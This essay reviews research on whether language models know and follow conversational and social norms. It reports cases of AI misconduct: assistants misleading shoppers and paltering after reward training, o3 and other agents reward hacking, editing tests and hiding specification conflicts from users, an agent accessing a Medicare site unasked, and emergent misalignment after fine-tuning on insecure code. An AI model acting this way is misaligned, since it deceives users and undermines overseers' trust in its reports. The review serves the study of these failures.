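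Suppose a novel has established that everyone passed an exam, and a parent asks the teacher how many passed. Suppose also that nine in ten teachers in such stories are honest, that an honest teacher answers "all" 90 per cent of the time and "some" otherwise, and that a dishonest teacher answers "all" 20 per cent of the time. The probability of "all" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83 per cent.

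Now suppose that an earlier chapter showed this teacher forging a register, an act 30 times as common in stories about dishonest teachers as in stories about honest ones. The odds that she is honest fall from 9:1 to 3:10. The probability of "all" is now 3/13 × 0.9 + 10/13 × 0.2, or about 36 per cent. Only the model's estimate of her honesty has changed, not its knowledge of what truthfulness requires.

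The model therefore uses the norm of truthfulness as a fact about speakers. It needs that fact to predict dishonest speakers too, since a liar tries to sound sincere and her victims are angry when they find out. So a good predictor is not strictly indifferent to the norm, because what it has learned about the norm influences almost everything it writes about people. But the norm is not itself a reason for the model to produce a true sentence, and makes one more likely only if the probable speaker would say it.

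This creates a problem for the test with the two folders. A base model that continues a story about an office assistant might spare the colleague's folder nearly every time because assistants in stories usually do. The experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the model itself gives weight to the norm. To check, the experimenter could keep the two folders the same but describe the assistant as careless. If that is enough to make the deletions common, the earlier restraint depended on what kind of character the model took the assistant to be.

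Prediction training alone gives no clear reason to suppose that a base model has hidden aims. In this it differs from an actor, who has his own aims before he takes a part and can play an honest servant convincingly without being honest. The model's output depends on the character it is continuing. Post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely, but experiments are needed to determine whether it also makes norms influence the model's output when the character changes.

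### Following norms by completing patterns

The argument so far contrasts a considerate person with a model that predicts what such a person would do. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) question this contrast in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They propose that people also decide what to do largely by completing patterns. On their theory, a person's brain samples a likely next step given what has gone before, roughly as a language model samples the next token.

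Leibo and colleagues explain norms in the same terms. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because others have done it before. A sanction is anything that expresses approval or disapproval, from praise to a raised eyebrow. Behaviour is normative if people, following a convention that holds widely among strangers, use sanctions to encourage it or to discourage the alternatives. Some norms are explicit, such as laws, but people also follow norms they can't state exactly, such as how close to stand when talking to someone.

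If this theory is right, people can sometimes follow a norm without first consulting it and deciding to care. They may leave a colleague's work alone because interfering with it never seriously occurs to them. A model that does the same by completing a pattern would then differ less from a person than the contrast suggests, although it might still lack what Schlangen calls norm participation.

Leibo and colleagues use the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost mobile phones. Earlier researchers expected that people would have to write such exceptions into the robot's goal. A robot that used a language model could instead follow an instruction to behave as a human janitor would. Leibo and colleagues think the failures of such systems look more like an actor forgetting his part than like indifference to side effects. Their main example is the jailbreak,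 in which a user's wording leads a model to abandon its usual restrictions. They consider King Midas, whose wish turned his food to gold, an unrealistic comparison for current systems.

They wrote this in 2024 about models that had learned mainly by imitating people. Their claim is less certain for agents that developers reward for completing long tasks. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, in which models pursued a benchmark objective past their limits, looks more like the failure earlier researchers expected. The incident alone does not show that the models were indifferent to norms, since they may have given a norm some weight but the objective more.

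The theory also allows for people who know the pattern and reject it. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that what a community considers appropriate may be morally wrong, as when societies accepted slavery. People who opposed slavery knew what their neighbours expected and acted against it because they cared about something else. A model that completed the usual pattern perfectly would have conformed. So sensitivity to social norms is not the same as being moral, and breaking one isn't always a sign of indifference.

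An experimenter would have to rule out ignorance and competing aims, and also a mistaken role, since a model that completes patterns may be continuing the wrong one. Suppose an assistant has started choosing at random between the colleague's folder and the discarded downloads. The experimenter could remind it that it is a careful assistant in a shared office, then repeat the choice. If it now spared the colleague's folder, it had probably lost track of its role. If it still chose at random but could say what a careful assistant would do, losing track of its role would no longer explain its behaviour.

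## Whether training can make a model disregard norms it knows

Training rewards a model for what it does, so a model may learn to break a norm it knows if doing so earns more reward. Researchers have studied this by measuring a model's knowledge and behavior separately after further training, and by asking models that had just broken a rule whether the user would have approved.

### Claims that no longer follow beliefs

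The most direct measurement is the Bullshit Index, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, based on Frankfurt's account of bullshit. It needs two numbers for each statement. One is the model's internal belief, p, which is the probability it gives to the statement in a multiple-choice question. The other, y, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that the statement is false. The index is:

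BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between beliefs and claims:

r = [(average p when y is 1) − (average p when y is 0)] ÷ (standard deviation of p) × √(q × (1 − q))

and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true.

Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others a probability of 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, r is −1 but the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on her beliefs as much as an honest speaker's do. If it asserts one statement from each pair and denies the other, r is 0 and the index is 1.

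Liang and colleagues applied the index to assistants in a simulated online shop. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks which of them has a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. Only the assistant can see the product descriptions, which may confirm the feature, rule it out or not mention it. The researchers compared two small open models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for satisfying customers immediately. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, one of the two models, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

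| What the description said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it, since its claims changed far more than its beliefs did.

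Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation when the description ruled the feature out, but it is harder to tell whether the norm was outweighed or had no weight at all. A false "yes" was always likely to please the customer. To test whether the norm had no weight, the experiment would have needed a case in which the true and false answers pleased the customer equally, and it did not include one. The truth also still affected the model's answers after training. The model claimed the feature 98 per cent of the time when the product had it and 68 per cent when it did not, whereas a model that gave weight only to pleasing people would have said "yes" equally often. A high index can therefore result from a large weight on pleasing people combined with a small weight on truth.

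The index can also mislead when beliefs hardly vary. GPT-4o scored 0.987 on a separate set of questions, all about products with a known fault. If a model always believes that the product is faulty, its beliefs barely vary, so a near-zero correlation between its beliefs and its claims is little evidence about its honesty.

The training also made four kinds of misleading talk more common. Paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead, rose the most, by 57.8 per cent. For example, an assistant selling a risky investment fund might mention its strong past returns and leave out the risks. This works because customers expect an adviser to mention anything important, so an assistant that palters exploits a conversational norm, much as a swindler does. The loss to customers associated with paltering nearly doubled after training.

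Another language model did the labelling. People agreed very little about what counted as bullshit, and the model's labels matched the majority opinion 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

In a different test, the researchers told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with commercial interests. All four kinds of misleading talk became more common, without any further training. This is better explained by other aims outweighing a norm of truthfulness than by indifference to the norm, because a model that gave truthfulness no weight would have less reason to mislead more when a competing aim appeared. The result is not decisive, because the instruction also gave the assistants a new reason to say misleading things.

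### The same code with and without permission

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to violate a norm in one subject can then misbehave in many others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

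Researchers call this emergent misalignment. How often it occurs depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same flawed answers as the original set, but in response to users who had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set produced broad misalignment.

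Both sets contained the same flawed code but differed in whether the request permitted the flaws, so the code alone cannot explain why only one set had this effect. A programmer wrongs someone who asks for help by secretly giving them unsafe code, but not by writing the same code as a classroom example. The model apparently learned the norm violation as well as the code.

Betley and colleagues suggested that the classroom examples were harmless because they could be explained without assuming that the assistant had bad intentions. A calculation like the earlier one about a dishonest teacher in a novel shows how this might work. Suppose 99 in 100 programmers mean well and leave an unmentioned flaw in 1% of their answers, while the other one is malicious and does so in half of all answers. One flawed answer reduces the odds that the programmer means well from 99:1 to about 2:1, and a second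 reduces them to about 1:25. But if the user asked for a flaw, both kinds of programmer would supply one, so the odds would stay at 99:1. Fine-tuning does not carry out this calculation, but it may have a similar effect if the model already distinguishes helpful authors from malicious ones.

Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom examples and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they worded the questions to resemble the training examples, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. In GPT-4.1, the legitimate purpose seems to have confined the bad behaviour to questions that resembled the training examples rather than prevented it.

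Nadaf repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters and did not find the original pattern. Training on unrequested flaws led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for training on the classroom examples. At the first step of training, however, the unrequested flaws pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, as expected. So a model can respond to whether the flaws were permitted without showing it in its eventual behaviour.

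Researchers have also tried adding an explanation for the bad answers to the training examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that describing the assistant as malicious in the training instructions made broad misalignment less common afterwards. The proposed reason is that the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained this way could still misbehave under some harmless instructions, including one to be direct and honest.

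### Villains in the training text

Training on material other than flawed code can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the model received only a numerical reward and saw no examples of how a malicious assistant talks, so it must have drawn on something it had already learned.

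Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some models that reason in writing described themselves as having a "bad boy persona". Nadaf found a related structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow task.

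Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of such features. The documents most closely connected with them included many stories about villains and domination. Training a model on these human-written documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but training it on questions and answers based on the same content did. Apparently a model has to learn to answer as a villain, not just learn about villains, to become reliably misaligned.

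Ignorance of the norms explains these results poorly. Wang and colleagues found that 200 examples of ordinary good behaviour, even on unrelated subjects, were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. So few examples could hardly have taught the model ethics from scratch, so it had probably kept its knowledge of the norms. The repair may be less complete than it looks, though. After training on 10,000 helpful examples, one of Dubiński and colleagues' models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the instructions resembled a programming task, its rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, at 0.41 per cent.

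Strict indifference also fits the results poorly. If a user says he is bored, a model that gave his safety no weight would suggest activities without regard to whether they were dangerous, while a model playing a villain would pick out the dangerous ones. The results are closest to the mistaken role described earlier, in which a model follows or breaks norms according to the character it is continuing.

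### What misaligned models report about themselves

If a misaligned model knows that its behaviour is harmful, it might describe itself as harmful. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code and asked them to rate themselves on traits such as honesty and harmlessness. On a scale where 1 is the most misaligned, the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after this training. It fell to 0.19 after they retrained the models on correct answers.

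This is evidence that models' descriptions of themselves can match their behaviour, but after training on some other datasets they do not. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, gave fine-tuned models descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which they resembled more. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned one at least 96 per cent of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they gave many harmful answers.

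The model trained on insecure code also tended not to identify its harmful answers as its own. When the researchers showed it one of its own answers beside an invented alternative, it picked its own 97 per cent of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14 per cent of the time when it was very harmful. This looks like ignorance of its own conduct, which is compatible with knowing the norm.

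The models that call themselves misaligned may not have much insight into themselves either. A villain in a story would say he is dangerous, so a model playing one could give the same answer without examining itself.

### Cheating that a model can recognise

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designer did not intend. In older examples, the program usually did not understand what the designer wanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes language models that cheated and could recognise that they had. It focuses on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

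In one programming task, METR asked o3 whether its plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times, so it had not simply misunderstood the request. But on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted. Those cases may show ignorance of the norm, or a belief that unusual solutions were part of the challenge.

Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference in METR's tests, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the results. The model planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original instructions and in 19 of 20 when asked to use methods the designer would probably have intended. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the request helped. When METR presented the task as part of scientific research with real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

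Since o3 could identify the violation and a reminder had little effect, it may have cheated because it gave the norm less weight than a high score, or because it gave the norm no weight at all. METR's tests cannot distinguish these explanations, because o3 could always gain a high score by cheating. METR thinks the behaviour probably comes from training that rewarded similar methods. Such training could teach a model to value a high score above the user's intention without removing all regard for that intention.

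Cheating was also far from universal. On one large collection of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs, though on one research task it eventually cheated in every run. People who took the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. The comparison is not exact, because people also had other ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

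Later studies found similar signs of awareness, but some of the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what agents wrote in 681 runs in which they had used one. In 404 runs, or 59.3 per cent, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether it was valid. But in 291 of these it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy, which is evidence that it understood how the shortcut worked, but not that it knew the user would object. The agent explicitly doubted the method in only the remaining 113 runs, about one in six of the 681.

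*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives examples of models stating a game's rules in their reasoning and then breaking them. These examples are good evidence that the models knew the rules in those cases. The paper also argues that the cheating was deliberate, since models that cheated once almost always cheated again. This is weaker evidence, because a player who has misunderstood a rule will also keep breaking it.

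### Conflicting instructions

Some apparent cheating comes from a conflict in what the user asked for. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave coding agents 20 small tasks that they could not complete in full. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that the task would be accepted when every test passed.

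Ozer and Nti counted an agent as cheating if it changed the tests or wrote a special exception to satisfy the contradictory test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. The reasoning of these three models mentioned the conflict 95 per cent of the time, but they clearly told the user about it only 27 per cent of the time.

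The models' own answers about shortcuts would not have predicted this. In an earlier part of the study, seven models answered 700 questions about workplace dilemmas as themselves and chose the shortcut once. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose it, even when the researchers asked it to imagine having human impulses.

The researchers then added a sentence saying that the specification took priority if a test contradicted it. None of seven models cheated in any of the 280 new episodes, 200 of which involved models that had cheated before. The researchers had not planned this test in advance, but the change is too large to be due to chance.

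The sentence's success suggests that many of the agents had been resolving a conflict between two instructions rather than disregarding a clear one. An agent might reasonably have thought the user cared most about passing every test. But the sentence also made passing the contradictory test less valuable, so an agent that cared only about having its work accepted might have changed its behaviour too. To rule out indifference, we would need a task in which the user clearly forbids the exception but the agent still gains by making it.

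The conflict does not excuse the agents' silence. A contractor who had to choose between a specification and a test would normally tell the client, who would want to know. The agents had this information but usually left it out of their reports, which broke the conversational norm of saying enough. The study does not establish whether they gave this norm a little weight or none.

### More literal assistants

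An assistant can also fail to do what a user wants because its developers trained it to guess less. OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1 says that the model follows instructions more closely and literally than earlier models, which were more likely to infer what a user intended. The guide adds that one clear sentence is usually enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

This is a change in how far the model goes beyond the words and does not imply that the model has forgotten what people usually mean. A developer whose program depends on exact instructions may prefer such a model. Someone who tells it to "delete the old files" may need to mention the colleague's folder. If the model deletes the folder after a vague instruction but spares it when the user adds a sentence about it, the model most likely gave the user's words priority over an unstated exception. Indifference would be more plausible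 if the model deleted the folder after the user had clearly excluded it.

It can be more serious when an agent does more than anyone asked. Ozer and Nti mention an OpenAI agent that accessed an Australian Medicare website in September 2026 without being told to. An agent could go beyond its task because it misjudged the limits or because it knowingly exceeded them, and the two problems would need different remedies.

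### Training that strengthens norms

Post-training often makes models more likely to follow the norms they know. Preference training produced gains in Yu and colleagues' experiments, and Vaugrante and colleagues reduced harmful answers by retraining models on correct ones. The two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's tests had also been through post-training.

The same general training method can strengthen one conversational norm and weaken another, apparently depending on what it rewards. If people can see whether an answer is polite, they can reward politeness fairly reliably. Customers in Liang and colleagues' shop could not see the product descriptions, so they could not tell whether a welcome answer was true. More than 80 per cent of the trained assistant's answers earned the highest rating, even though it misled customers more often than before.

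Penalising bad behaviour has a similar limitation. METR warns that if developers punish only the cheating they detect, a model may learn to cheat less visibly. METR considers it safer to remove the incentive to cheat by correcting the scoring flaws that reward it.

### Which norms an assistant should follow

Developers also have to decide which norms to reward. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that removing harmful outputs one at a time does not settle what good conversation is. It proposes starting with Grice's maxims and adding ideals suited to the purpose of the conversation.

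In one example, a user upset about politics asks what to do, and an assistant suggests "whatever makes you feel better". Taken literally, this includes bullying a colleague. People use context to rule out that interpretation, as they do when they assume that "the old files" does not include somebody else's work.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *In conversation with AI* (2022), a shorter account of the proposal, compares three settings. An assistant for scientists should make only claims that have enough evidence, or say how uncertain its claims are. An assistant that moderates a political debate should emphasize tolerance, civility and respect more. An assistant that helps write stories can invent things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that no single set of standards suits every assistant, and that even standards of truthfulness vary with the context.

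The people in a conversation may have different purposes. A shop wants to sell its products, and its customer wants to know whether a television has an OLED screen. If the shop's purpose determined the norms, paltering could count as good sales conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of advice could avoid this result, because on their account a directive, such as a recommendation, is correct only if it serves a goal the listener has reason to pursue. A recommendation that depends on hiding a fault from the customer would usually fail this test, however well it served the shop.

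*Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) distinguishes more sharply between ethical alignment and conversational alignment. An assistant might have good values and still be a poor conversational partner because it loses track of what the speakers have already established. The paper's CONTEXT-ALIGN framework sets out what an assistant should be able to do with this shared background. For example, it should know which restaurant "there" refers to in "We should go there", and recognise that "My knee is hurting" may be a request to choose somewhere close.

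Sterken and Kirkpatrick think the design of current models may limit how far they can meet these standards. A model can process only a certain amount of text at once, so it may lose access to the early part of a long conversation. Instructions that a developer writes in advance are also a poor substitute for the shared understanding that two speakers build and revise as they talk.

Suppose a user says at the start of a long job that "old" means from before January, and the assistant later deletes a file from March because the definition is no longer in the text it can process. The assistant has broken an agreed norm for using the word, but through ignorance, so a better memory would help. The assistant in the simulated shop had access to the product description when it gave the false answer, so a better memory would not have helped the customers.
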